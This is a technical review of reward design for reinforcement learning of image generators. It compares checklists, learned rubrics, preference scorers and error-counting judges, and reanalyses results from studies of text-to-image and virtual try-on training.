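Suppose one image is correct except that it shows two cows instead of three. The judge assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of the nine correct answers and 0.05 to "three cows". In a second image everything is correct but slightly unclear, and all ten probabilities are 0.86. The arithmetic mean is 0.86 for both images. The geometric mean is 0.71 for the first and 0.86 for the second, because one very low probability sharply lowers the product.

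Kamath and colleagues compared these scores with people's verdicts on whether an image matched its whole prompt. With the geometric mean, Soft-TIFA scored a randomly chosen correct image higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 94.5% of the time. The figure was 92.4% for VQAScore, which uses the same judge's answer to a single question about the whole prompt. With the arithmetic mean, Soft-TIFA reached 93.0%, so most of the small advantage over VQAScore comes from how the answers are combined. Soft-TIFA's accuracy also fell less than VQAScore's on generators newer than the judge.

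Checking facts individually also shows how far generators were from following complex prompts. In the best case, people marked 85.3% of the facts correct but only 35.8% of the images correct in every fact. If facts failed independently at that rate, about 38% of images would be fully correct, so a few common errors spread over many prompts could explain the low figure. Scores have since risen a great deal. The system in *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), which can generate or edit up to five times per prompt, reached a geometric mean of 84.3, compared with 44.6 for the best generator in Kamath and colleagues' tests. This doesn't mean it got 84.3% of the prompts right, because incorrect images also add to the average. The image with two cows, for example, would add 0.71.

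Yu and Lu compared GenEval 2 with PickScore on 307,772 images from four recent generators. Nearly all the images had high PickScores, with a standard deviation of less than 5% of the mean, compared with 18–23% for GenEval 2. They conclude that preference scores have become too uniform to train strong generators. But GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a narrow range matters only if the remaining differences are mostly noise. A more telling result is that when they paired images made for the same prompt, the two metrics ranked the same image higher only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. PickScore is therefore almost no help in identifying which image has the facts right, although people might still prefer the image with the higher PickScore.

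### From criteria to a reward

A rubric reward is usually a weighted share of the criteria an image meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the image meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. For the woman on the bridge, a rubric might give a weight of 3 each to the red hat and the bridge, and 2 each to the wave and normal hands. A blue hat alone would then reduce the reward to 0.7, and a sixth finger alone would reduce it to 0.8.

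The criteria can differ for each prompt. In *RubricRL* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini drafts criteria several times, with the topics in a different order each time, and then picks the ten most important. The same model marks each image, and the reward is the plain average of the marks. This reward is rather coarse, since ten criteria allow only eleven different values and a group of 24 images must therefore contain ties. The judge's instructions also affect the marks. *Lens* (2026) has GPT-4.1-mini return 1 if the image fully meets a criterion and 0 if it clearly fails, which leaves partial success undefined.

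Weighted sums also let many small successes make up for a serious failure. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, prevents this with a veto. The rubric lists pitfalls, and an answer that falls into one loses all its other credit.

In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead wrote one fixed list of yes/no questions for all prompts, with 61 for images and 64 for videos. They began with scales for qualities such as clarity, then turned the steps on each scale into separate questions. Annotators answered about 3 million questions on 48,000 images and 2 million on 33,000 videos, agreeing on about 89% of them. Xu and colleagues used these answers to train a vision-language model to answer the same questions about new images.

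Xu and colleagues learn the weights from people's choices between images, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as the overall scorers. The score is a weighted sum of answers, so anyone can see how much each answer counts. On still images, VisionReward was about as accurate as the overall scorers. It matched people's choices in 81.7% of pairs on the test set of HPSv2's dataset, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2 itself. On Xu and colleagues' own test it reached 59.5%, compared with 57.6% for PickScore. Its clearest advantage was on their video test, where it scored 72.1% and the next best judge scored 62.5%, though PickScore was one point ahead on another video test.

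Xu and colleagues also used the separate answers, rather than only their total, to choose training pairs. When they trained the generator SDXL on ordinary preference pairs, it picked up biases on several of the qualities in their list. So they kept only pairs in which the preferred image scored at least as high as the other in every broad category. This excludes pairs in which a beautiful picture that ignores its prompt is preferred to one that follows it. The rule works for methods that train on pairs, such as DPO, but not for GRPO, which doesn't use them.

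### Learning the rules from preferences

Writing dozens of good questions and labelling millions of answers is a lot of work. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo et al., 2026) derives a rubric from just 256 pairs of images with known human preferences. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash generates an explanation of why people might have preferred the winner and turns it into general rules. A judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, then scores every image on every rule by the probability it gives to "yes".

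Many of the rules are redundant or useless, so the next step is to choose weights that predict people's choices while keeping the list short:

$$\min_{w}\; \lambda\sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_i \log\,\text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\Delta s_{ij}\Big)$$

For pair $i$ and rule $j$, $\Delta s_{ij}$ is the preferred image's mark minus the other's. The first part of the objective adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unit of weight, so a rule that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of zero. The second part is the Bradley–Terry loss. Kao and colleagues keep up to 20 rules with positive weights. They then show Gemini pairs that the rubric still ranks wrongly, ask it what the rubric missed, add the new rules and choose the weights again, for ten rounds in all.

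On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the resulting rubric agreed with people in 62.5% of pairs, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. The same judge without rules scored only 26.5% when it rated images one at a time, mainly because it gave so many ties. Counting each tie as half right raises that to 58.0%, so the rules added about 4.5 points. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 was well ahead, with 74.0% to the rubric's 63.9%. HPSv3 was trained on about a million pairs similar to those in that test set, which evidently gave it an advantage over a rubric built from a few hundred.

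The rubric did better as a reward when Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and changed only the judge. The AutoRule rows in the table use rules from a similar process, but with equal weights and no selection.

| Reward | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.3 | 62.7 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 |
| AutoRule, from HPSv3's data | 69.1 | 67.2 |
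| AutoRubric-T2I, from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 67.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 |
| AutoRule, from PickScore's data | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from PickScore's data | 70.8 | 69.0 |

Written rules alone clearly beat the overall scorer in only one of the four comparisons, HPSv3 on long prompts. Selecting and weighting the rules improved the results further in all four. In a survey, 30 graduate students chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the image from the model trained with AutoRubric-T2I 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, though 20 prompts is a small sample.

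In one of Kao and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 training steps, the generator trained on HPSv3 added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. The rubric scored the same image well for visual quality but poorly for detail and structure. The generator trained on the rubric drew only the hat and the snowball.

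However, the rubric learns from the same human choices as the scorers and can inherit their priorities. In the list derived from HPSv3's data, the heaviest rule rewards realistic and sophisticated lighting and has a weight of 1.52, while the heaviest rule about including every requested object has a weight of 0.50. Another rule, weighted 0.76, favours "compositional impact and atmospheric depth over literal semantic accuracy", and gives object counts as an example of what can be sacrificed. HPSv3 may well have a similar bias, but in the rubric a developer can find the rule and delete it.

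### Using both kinds of reward

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for combining an overall score with checklists in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Several of them work at Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people choose between images without knowing which models made them. They trained FLUX.2-dev, which has 32 billion parameters, and Ideogram 4, the highest-ranked open model on the leaderboard at the time. Their training method, DiffusionNFT, turns each image's standing in its group of 24 into a weight between 0 and 1, so it doesn't need the probability of each step.

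The first part of their reward is a preference score, which comes from PickScore in some runs and from a new scorer trained on about 5 million Arena votes in others. The second part is a faithfulness checklist for each prompt. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 182,000 questions for 10,000 prompts, and Qwen3.6-27B answers them during training. Some questions depend on others, so if the cows are missing from the monkey picture, the questions about their number, colour and both spatial relations also count as failed. The image then loses five points out of ten instead of one.

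A third part, the constraint checklist, checks for unwanted content, such as scenery behind a logo that was meant to have no background. This would be unfair for many prompts, since a picture of a country road may reasonably include flowers that the prompt didn't mention. Another Gemini model therefore labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the constraint score counts only for strict prompts, about 31% of the total. When two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts, their judgement of whether a prompt was strict matched the model's label in 89.5% of cases.

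#### Checks against reward hacking

Ban and colleagues first trained FLUX.2-dev on these three parts, then examined 205 of the resulting model's failures. The model repeatedly added garbled lettering to pictures that needed no text and made illustrations look like photographs.

They wrote separate checks for garbled text and for illustrations that have become too photographic. Garbled text is visible in a single image, so the first check is pointwise, meaning that the judge assesses each image on its own. It is harder to tell from one image whether an illustration has become too photographic, so the second check is reference-based. The judge compares the new image with one that the original model made for the same prompt and picks the more photorealistic one. It compares them in both orders to reduce position bias. This check applies only where photorealism would go against the prompt.

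An obvious way to use these checks would be to add points for passing them. Ban and colleagues use them only to cancel points. They rescale each part of the reward to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the batch, then compute

$$R = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0) + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{constr}}$$

where the $z$ terms are the rescaled preference, faithfulness and constraint scores. The switch $v$ is 1 if the image fails a hacking check that applies to it, and $g$ is 1 if the prompt is strict. Suppose an image scores 1.2 for preference, 0.5 for faithfulness and −0.3 for constraints. Its reward is 1.4, but garbled lettering would cancel the 1.2 and leave 0.2. Had its preference score been −0.4, the veto would have changed nothing. An image earns nothing for passing a hacking check, so the generator can't raise its reward by learning to please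 the check.

#### Results

Ban and colleagues had two AI judges compare images from the trained model and the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, so 50 means no improvement. The faithfulness-only run used neither preference scorer.

| Reward | Arena scorer: Gemini 3.5 Flash | Arena scorer: GPT-5.4 | PickScore: Gemini 3.5 Flash | PickScore: GPT-5.4 |
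|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| With constraints | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| With constraints and hacking checks | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

Training on preference and faithfulness together worked much better than training on either alone. Training on preference alone made images follow their prompts less and less closely, while training on faithfulness alone washed out detail and lost requested styles. The evidence for the constraint checklist is weaker. It added 5.3 and 7.4 points in two of the four columns but only 0.4 in the other two, well within the margin of error of about ±2.5 points.

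In all four columns, applying constraints only to strict prompts was 0.6 to 11.2 points better than applying them to every prompt. When Ban and colleagues replaced the veto with added points for passing the hacking checks, Gemini's figure fell from 63.5% to 52.6% with the Arena scorer and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore.

The hacking checks changed the makeup of the model's wins but did not raise its overall win rate. With the Arena scorer, clean lettering accounted for 9% of wins, up from 3% without the checks, and faithfulness for 16%, up from 9%. The models trained with and without the checks lost on largely different prompts, which may be why averaging their weights produced the best model in every column. Averaging two versions from a single training run helped less.

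More preference data also helped. The combined reward won 53.7% of comparisons when its scorer was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 votes and 64.2% with all of them. This suggests that a good overall scorer is still useful alongside checklists.

Ideogram 4 was harder to improve. Training damaged its lettering, so Ban and colleagues had to add a reward for correct lettering to every run. With the Arena scorer and Gemini as judge, the model won 26.6% of comparisons after training on preference, 40.1% with faithfulness added and 55.3% with the constraint checklist as well. In this setup, training improved the model only when the checklist was included.

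People then voted on the trained models on the Arena leaderboard. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 to 1190 with the three-part reward and to 1202 for the averaged model. The 69-point gain means people should prefer the averaged model to the original about 60% of the time. Ideogram 4's rating rose from 1204 to 1224, which means people should prefer the trained version about 53% of the time, and it became the highest-rated open model. Each new rating has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the difference between the two trained versions of FLUX.2-dev could be due to chance.

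These votes are good evidence for the combined reward, though voters on the same site also supplied the data for the Arena scorer. People did not rate models trained on preference or faithfulness alone, so the only evidence of how much each part contributed comes from the AI judges. Ban and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and used the same 1,000 prompts to choose the best of five saved versions and to report results. On 791 other prompts, without selecting again, they found a similar order. The averaged model won 60.1% of comparisons, preference and faithfulness together won 55.6%, and preference alone won 52.7%.

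### Where lists fall short

Even when the questions are detailed, the generator usually receives only one number, so a monkey picture with two cows and another with three brown cows can get the same reward. Yu and Lu avoid this by giving each fact its own advantage. But Ban and colleagues improved their generators with a single total, so better questions can help even when the answers are combined before the update.

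A criterion that every image in a group meets has no effect, because it raises the group's average by the same amount as each reward. This is a particular risk for general rules such as "the main subject is recognisable". AutoRubric-T2I removes rules that fail to separate the images in its training pairs, but those images may differ far more than 24 images made by one generator for one prompt. It also instructs its judge to answer yes when a rule concerns something the prompt didn't mention, so a rule about watercolour would give nearly the same mark to every image if the prompt didn't mention watercolour.

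Generators can also satisfy a checklist while spoiling something it doesn't cover. The picture with the extra person would pass every question about the hat, the snowball and their positions. Ban and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used preference and faithfulness without constraints. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the model added a solid wooden horse on the table. An extra object can make a requested idea easier for the judge to recognise, so a checklist may encourage generators to add clutter.

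A more basic gap is that a list of prompt facts doesn't cover artifacts. For example, no prompt for the woman on the bridge would specify five fingers on each hand. A rubric can include a question about hands, and ArtifactReward checks for artifacts in general. The judge could also count whatever errors it finds instead of working through a list written in advance.

Evaluations that reuse the training questions miss the same kinds of errors. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses two safeguards against this. A second judge, InternVL3.5-38B, answers the same GenEval 2 questions as the official one, which can expose a generator that has learned the first judge's mistakes. The second judge also answers four further questions about visual styles the prompt didn't request. Someone still has to think of those styles first, just as Ban and colleagues had to look through 205 failures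 before they knew to check for garbled text.

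## Counting errors as a reward: the virtual try-on comparison

A judge can look for whatever errors an image contains instead of working through a checklist, and training can reward the generator for making few errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training one generator under four rewards. The July 2026 revision keeps the main figures of the March version and adds results from a second evaluator.

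In virtual try-on, the generator receives a photo of a person, called the source, and a photo of a garment, and draws the person wearing the garment. A sleeve of the wrong length spoils the result for a shopper, even if the picture is attractive.

### The argument for counting errors

Rubrics as Rewards, the rubric method in the comparison, suits fields such as medicine, where an expert can write a model answer and a language model can turn it into criteria. Ikezogwo and colleagues argue that counting errors should work better than describing an ideal answer when three conditions hold. First, many different outputs are acceptable. Second, an output is good if it follows its inputs and has no visible errors. Third, the errors fall into a few recognisable kinds that a judge can find by inspection.

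Virtual try-on seems to suit error counting because a dress can fall into different folds and still be right, while a missing collar is always wrong. The paper argues that without a reference answer, a rubric will be either too general to separate the images or so specific that it penalises acceptable alternatives.

Work on language models gives this some support. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts and found that most of the weight went to things a response should contain and little to errors it should avoid. Training greatly improved results on the first kind of criterion, but results on the second stayed flat or declined. So rubrics tend to neglect errors, but this doesn't show that a judge can count errors reliably. The third condition depends on the judge as much as on the task.

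### Four rewards for one generator

All four rewards use GPT-5-mini as the judge and cover the same five aspects: garment transfer (placement, sleeve and hem length, neckline), attribute preservation (colour, pattern, texture), realism, lighting, and source integrity (leaving the person's face, hair and background unchanged).

In direct scoring, the judge gives one overall score between 0 and 1. It first rates the five aspects, then sets the overall score at roughly the mean of those ratings, or lower if one aspect is terrible. Training uses only the overall score.

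Rubric scoring takes two requests. In the first, the judge writes 18 to 30 criteria for the pair of photos. Essential criteria have a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4 and optional ones 1 or 2, while pitfalls have negative weights from −2 to −5. In the second, it marks each criterion as passed or failed. The reward is the weighted share from the previous section, with penalties added:

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\sum_{j\in P} w_j + \sum_{j\in F} w_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

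Here $P$ is the set of positive criteria the image meets and $F$ is the set of pitfalls it falls into.

In explicit error counting, the judge lists every error with its aspect and a severity between 0 and 1, and a formula turns the list into a reward. The appendix gives it as

$$R_{\text{explicit}} = 1 - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a=1}^{5}\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{k=1}^{n_a} w_{a,k}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of errors in aspect $a$ and $w_{a,k}$ is the severity of each. This is a strange formula, because it averages severities instead of adding them. An image with one severe error in an aspect, at a severity of 1, has a penalty of 1 there. If the judge also notices a trivial flaw of 0.1, the penalty drops to 0.55, so the image with more errors gets the higher reward. The main text describes something more sensible, a reward that falls as the weighted total of errors rises.

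In implicit error counting, the judge's instructions are to count errors by aspect and severity but not to return the counts. It returns a score $R_a$ between 0 and 1 for each aspect, and the reward is their average:

$$R_{\text{implicit}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a=1}^{5} R_a$$

The judge therefore determines how much each error lowers the scores. It also returns a short list of errors, but the list comes after the scores and does not affect training.

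Direct scoring and both kinds of error counting need one judge call per image, or 12 for a group of 12. Ikezogwo and colleagues count two calls per image for rubric scoring, or 24. But the rubric depends on the pair of photos, which the whole group shares, so writing it once would reduce the total to 13.

### Group calibration

A judge may be stricter on some pairs of photos than on others. To correct for this, Ikezogwo and colleagues rescale the error-counting rewards within each group:

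$$z_i = \frac{R_i - \text{median}(R)}{1.4826\cdot \text{MAD}(R) + \varepsilon} \qquad\qquad R_i^{\text{cal}} = 0.05 + 0.95\,\text{sigmoid}(z_i)$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a reward from the group's median. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation, and the tiny $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. An image at the median always receives 0.525, an image one MAD above it receives 0.679, and an image one MAD below it receives 0.371.

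GRPO already cancels any shift or scaling of a group's scores, so calibration only adds the sigmoid's S-shaped curve, which pulls extreme scores closer to the rest. This should help when a single outlier would otherwise dominate the group.

### The experiment

The generator is FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor with 12 billion parameters. It first had 6,200 steps of ordinary training on try-on photos. Ikezogwo and colleagues then trained it for 60 steps of GRPO under each reward, using 10,000 pairs of photos. For each pair the generator made 12 images, and the update used only the four with the highest rewards and the four with the lowest.

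The paper introduces MDressBench, a test set of pairs in which the person's current clothes and the new garment differ as much as possible, such as a person in short sleeves and a long-sleeved garment. It has 350 pairs with a flat product photo of the garment and 350 in which someone else is wearing it. Each trained generator made eight images per pair, and GPT-5 evaluated them.

The main measure is cascaded error counting. The judge first lists the errors in a block of images made from the same two photos. A program merges different wordings of the same error, and the judge checks every image in the block again against the merged list. It then uses the list to evaluate later blocks and can add new errors to it. A major error counts as 5 and a minor error as 1, so lower totals are better.

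The last column of the table uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from a different family, as the evaluator.

| Reward | Flat photos, GPT-5 | Worn garments, GPT-5 | Worn garments, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.02 | 5.49 | 7.11 |
| Direct scoring | 5.37 | 5.28 | 5.55 |
| Rubric scoring | 5.60 | 5.53 | 5.91 |
| Explicit error counting | 6.03 | 5.72 | – |
| Implicit error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 | 5.38 |

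Implicit counting comes first in every column. Explicit counting did not improve results on flat photos and made them worse on worn garments, where rubric scoring was also slightly worse than no reinforcement learning. On flat photos, the generator trained with implicit counting also did better on direct and rubric scores than the generators trained on those scores. GPT-5's direct score was 0.854 for its images and 0.840 for those of the generator trained on direct scores. Its rubric score was 0.875, compared with 0.826 for the generator trained on rubrics. So using an error count as the main measure doesn't by itself explain why implicit counting did best.

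### The dress without sleeves

Ikezogwo and colleagues explain why explicit counting failed by showing how three of the rewards ranked try-on images of a brown tulle dress with long, sheer sleeves. The letters are ranks within each row, so A is not the same image in every row.

| Reward | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.057 | 0.000 |
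| Rubric | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.724 | 0.649 | 0.460 | 0.419 | 0.329 | 0.276 |
| Implicit | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.747 | 0.679 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.303 | 0.199 |

Image A is missing the sleeves, but under explicit counting the judge reported no errors in it, so it received a perfect reward. Image B has the sleeves, but the judge noticed a flattened skirt and a visible seam at the waist, and gave it 0.874. This is a rank inversion, where the judge gives the worse of two outputs the higher reward. Image F was one of the best in the group, but the judge listed 11 errors in it and it came sixth. The judge listed 15 errors in image G and 17 in image H.

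The rewards in this row fall by about 0.063 for each error, whatever its severity. This matches neither the formula in the appendix nor the weighted total in the main text. If training used the same rule, a missing sleeve would lower the reward no more than a rough seam, even when the judge noticed the missing sleeve.

Such rewards have a known weakness when the error list is empty. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which rewards image captions according to their severity-weighted errors, warns that giving full marks when the judge lists no errors can make short or non-committal captions look good. The sleeveless dress was not an isolated case. Around step 40, the explicit judge listed no errors for 24.5% of 216 images and as many as 26 for others.

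#### Why calibration doesn't help

Calibration changes the distances between rewards but never their order. When the eight images in the explicit row are treated as a group, the uncalibrated rewards give image A an advantage of +1.29, B +0.95 and F −0.57. After calibration, the advantages are +1.27, +0.97 and −0.63. Training still encourages the missing sleeves more than the correct ones and discourages one of the best pictures.

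A shared error list can correct the order because it makes the judge recheck the images. Once the judge has written "missing long sleeves" for one image, it has to check the others, including A, for the same fault. But Ikezogwo and colleagues used the shared list only for evaluation, so they did not test whether it would make explicit counting work as a reward.

#### The other two rankings

Implicit counting put the four images with sleeves above the four without. The scores for D and E, 0.679 and 0.371, are exactly the calibrated values for images one MAD above and below the median, so the gap between them is less decisive than it looks. The explicit rewards reach 0, so they can't have been calibrated, and the sizes of the gaps in the two rows aren't comparable. The implicit order is still clearly better. The judge's scores for garment transfer also make sense, at 0.90 for the images with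 sleeves and 0.60 to 0.65 for those without.

The rubric ranked A and B highest, although both had a misplaced neckline, and ranked better copies of the dress lower. Ikezogwo and colleagues partly blame the 19 of the rubric's 37 checks that look for general faults, such as blur and duplicated limbs. Every image passed these, which they say inflated the scores of images that got the dress wrong. This explanation doesn't work, at least under their own formula, because avoiding a pitfall adds nothing to the reward. Even if it did, GRPO would cancel out any amount added equally to every image. Their other explanation is more convincing: a pass/fail mark treats a slightly shifted neckline and a missing sleeve as equal failures.

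#### Does listing errors cause the noise?

Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that listing errors is too noisy for training and that the judge should do the adding up itself. However, their implicit judge also wrote error lists, and these were much steadier in length. Around step 40 they had a median of 5 errors and a maximum of 10, and none was empty. The same model wrote both kinds of list, so the difference probably comes from the instructions, and perhaps partly from the images, since the two rewards were training separate generators. Scoring five aspects first may lead the judge to make about one remark on each, which would make the counts steady but not necessarily accurate.

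Results from language models are mixed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.6 when the judge turned a rubric into one overall score, and 29.5 when training used the sum of separate marks. This supports letting the judge weigh the criteria. In *MatrixReward* (2026), however, judging each criterion in its own request gave a slightly better average (63.0) than collecting all the decisions in one request (62.2). Separate judgements can evidently work if the judge makes them carefully. The explicit reward in the try-on study is a poor test of error lists in general because its formula is odd.

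### What each reward taught the generator to exploit

Ikezogwo and colleagues looked through the images and found that reward hacking differed by reward. Training on rubrics blurred the fabric, probably because smooth cloth has fewer visible pattern errors and so passes more checks. Direct scoring led to strong colours and high contrast, which make a picture striking but can misrepresent the garment. Under implicit counting, the generator sometimes changed a plain background to look more like the one in the garment photo. Explicit counting led to no consistent form of hacking because its rewards were too erratic to exploit.

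The background changes are one reason implicit counting improved source integrity by only 0.6% over rubric scoring on worn garments. Changes to pose and limbs were more common, making up 38% of source integrity errors, compared with 25% for backgrounds. In one case the generator moved an arm to suit a long sleeve. Source integrity scores also varied less within a group than garment transfer scores, with standard deviations of 0.060–0.074 against 0.102–0.170. The reward averages the five aspects before GRPO compares the images, so an aspect that barely varies has little influence on which image ranks highest.

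Training past step 40 made the results worse. With implicit counting, the error measure on flat photos was lowest at step 40 (4.80) and rose to 5.31 by step 60. Over the same period, the training judge's realism score fell back to its starting level, and its lighting score fell below where it had started. Rubric scoring also had its best result, 5.06, at step 40.

Ikezogwo and colleagues nevertheless describe implicit counting as improving smoothly, because its average reward ended the run above its starting value, while the other rewards had fallen. But the implicit counting reward is calibrated so that the median image in every group scores 0.525, however good or bad the group is. The average can move a little with the spread of the scores, but it doesn't measure whether the images improved as a whole.

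### How much of the lead comes from counting errors

Implicit counting beats rubric scoring by 0.28 on flat photos and 0.33 on worn garments. It beats direct scoring by only 0.06 and 0.08, or between 1% and 2%, while individual results have a standard deviation of about 1.5 to 1.7. Small choices in the training set-up mattered more than this lead over direct scoring. When Ikezogwo and colleagues trained on all 12 images in each group instead of eight, implicit counting improved from 5.31 to 4.80 on flat photos but worsened from 5.20 to 5.27 on worn garments.

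The two rewards differ in more than the instruction to count errors. Direct scoring uses the judge's own overall score, whereas implicit counting averages five aspect scores. Implicit counting is also calibrated, and direct scoring apparently isn't, since its average reward during training was above the maximum that calibration allows. Without calibration, implicit counting scored 5.26 on worn garments, only 0.03 ahead of direct scoring.

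A cleaner test would have been to train on the calibrated average of the direct judge's ratings, which would have been easy because that judge already rates the same five aspects. The two rewards would then have differed only in the instruction to count errors. In the existing comparison, the lead could come from the instruction, the averaging, the calibration or chance.

#### An average made mostly of dresses

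The overall figures also give far too much weight to dresses. Each half of MDressBench is supposed to contain 79 tops, 122 lower-body garments such as trousers and skirts, and 149 dresses, so dresses should make up 43% of the average. But the published results for the three categories add up to the overall figures only if dresses make up about 93%, tops 5% and lower-body garments 2%. This holds for every reward and for both evaluators. Weighting the categories by their stated numbers gives a different picture:

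| Reward | Flat photos, GPT-5 | Worn garments, GPT-5 | Worn garments, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.73 | 5.60 | 7.04 |
| Direct scoring | 5.20 | 5.32 | 5.98 |
| Rubric scoring | 5.38 | 5.62 | 5.61 |
| Explicit error counting | 5.83 | 5.47 | – |
| Implicit error counting | 5.02 | 5.47 | 5.71 |

Implicit counting now has a larger lead on flat photos, but on worn garments direct scoring does best with GPT-5 and rubrics do best with Qwen3.6. Explicit counting, which had seemed to fail, ties with implicit counting in the middle column because it had the fewest errors of any method on worn lower-body garments.

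The evaluation may really have included very few tops and lower-body garments. If so, the original averages are correct, but the lower-body results rest on about seven pairs of photos, the recalculated figures are unreliable, and the study is essentially a test on dresses. Either way, it doesn't show that implicit counting is best for clothing in general.

#### A judge from another family

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 may miss the same errors, so a generator could learn to score well with both without improving. The Qwen3.6 evaluation helps check for this. All the trained generators listed there had clearly fewer errors than the starting model, and implicit counting still ranked first in the published averages. On measures other than errors, however, it had almost no advantage over direct scoring. Both generators had a direct score of 0.919, and their five aspect scores differed by no more than 0.001.

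Ikezogwo and colleagues also write that four trained models scored between 5.09 and 5.91 under Qwen3.6, but their table lists only three, the best of which is implicit counting at 5.38. The missing model must therefore have scored higher. It could be the one trained with explicit counting, or a version of implicit counting without calibration.

### Standard image metrics

Ikezogwo and colleagues also tested their generators on VITON-HD and DressCode, two older collections of try-on photos. The person in the original photo is already wearing the garment, so the generated image can be compared with a real one. SSIM measures how similar two images are in structure, and LPIPS measures how much the features a neural network extracts from them differ. FID and KID compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. Higher is better for SSIM and lower is better for the rest. The second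 column gives the best result among six try-on models from other groups.

| Metric | Best outside model | Direct scoring | Implicit, uncalibrated | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITON-HD, LPIPS | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| VITON-HD, SSIM | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.875 | 0.892 |
| VITON-HD, FID | 5.43 | 4.98 | 5.19 | 5.12 |
| VITON-HD, KID | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| DressCode, LPIPS | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
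| DressCode, SSIM | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.927 |
| DressCode, FID | 3.99 | 3.68 | 3.98 | 3.61 |
| DressCode, KID | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Implicit counting matches or beats the best outside model on six of the eight metrics, the result Ikezogwo and colleagues emphasise. Direct scoring does so on four. Implicit counting beats direct scoring on five metrics and loses on three, mostly by small margins. Without calibration, it loses to direct scoring on all eight. On these tests, the instruction to count errors gave no visible benefit on its own.

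FID, KID, SSIM and LPIPS are at best a rough guide to virtual try-on quality. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues, 2026) points out that FID and KID describe sets of images and can't assess a single one, while SSIM and LPIPS need a real photo of the same person in the same garment, which a shop rarely has.

### What people prefer

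The study's one comparison with human judgement tests the error measure. Annotators ranked eight images for each of 25 pairs of photos. Cascaded error counting picked their favourite 60% of the time, compared with 30% for both direct and rubric scoring and 12.5% for a random guess. With only 25 cases, the margin of error on the 60% is nearly 20 points either way. The images also came from the generator before reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether error counts still match human preferences after a generator has been trained to raise a judge's scores. Ikezogwo and colleagues acknowledge that the study has no human comparison of images from the four trained generators.

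Larger human studies of try-on are feasible. Hirakawa and colleagues collected 431,800 usable ratings of 62,688 images. *Beyond Global Realism* (2026) trained a try-on generator on seven separate scores for how well it reproduces the garment, then had people compare its images with the original model's in a blind test. Their judgements agreed with the improvement in the automatic scores.

General-purpose judges also often disagree with people. *TryOnReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4, a later model than the evaluator in the four-reward study, matched people's overall choice in 59% of pairs with flat garment photos and 65% with worn garments. The paper's own judge, trained on about 99,000 human comparisons, reached 75% and 73% respectively. With evaluators this unreliable, a difference of 1% or 2% between two rewards means little unless people can see the difference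 too.

Li and colleagues also trained a generator under several rewards and had GPT-5 rate the results from 1 to 5:

| Reward | Flat photos | Worn garments |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.51 | 3.05 |
| HPSv3 | 3.27 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a rubric | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| TryOnReward | 3.65 | 3.56 |

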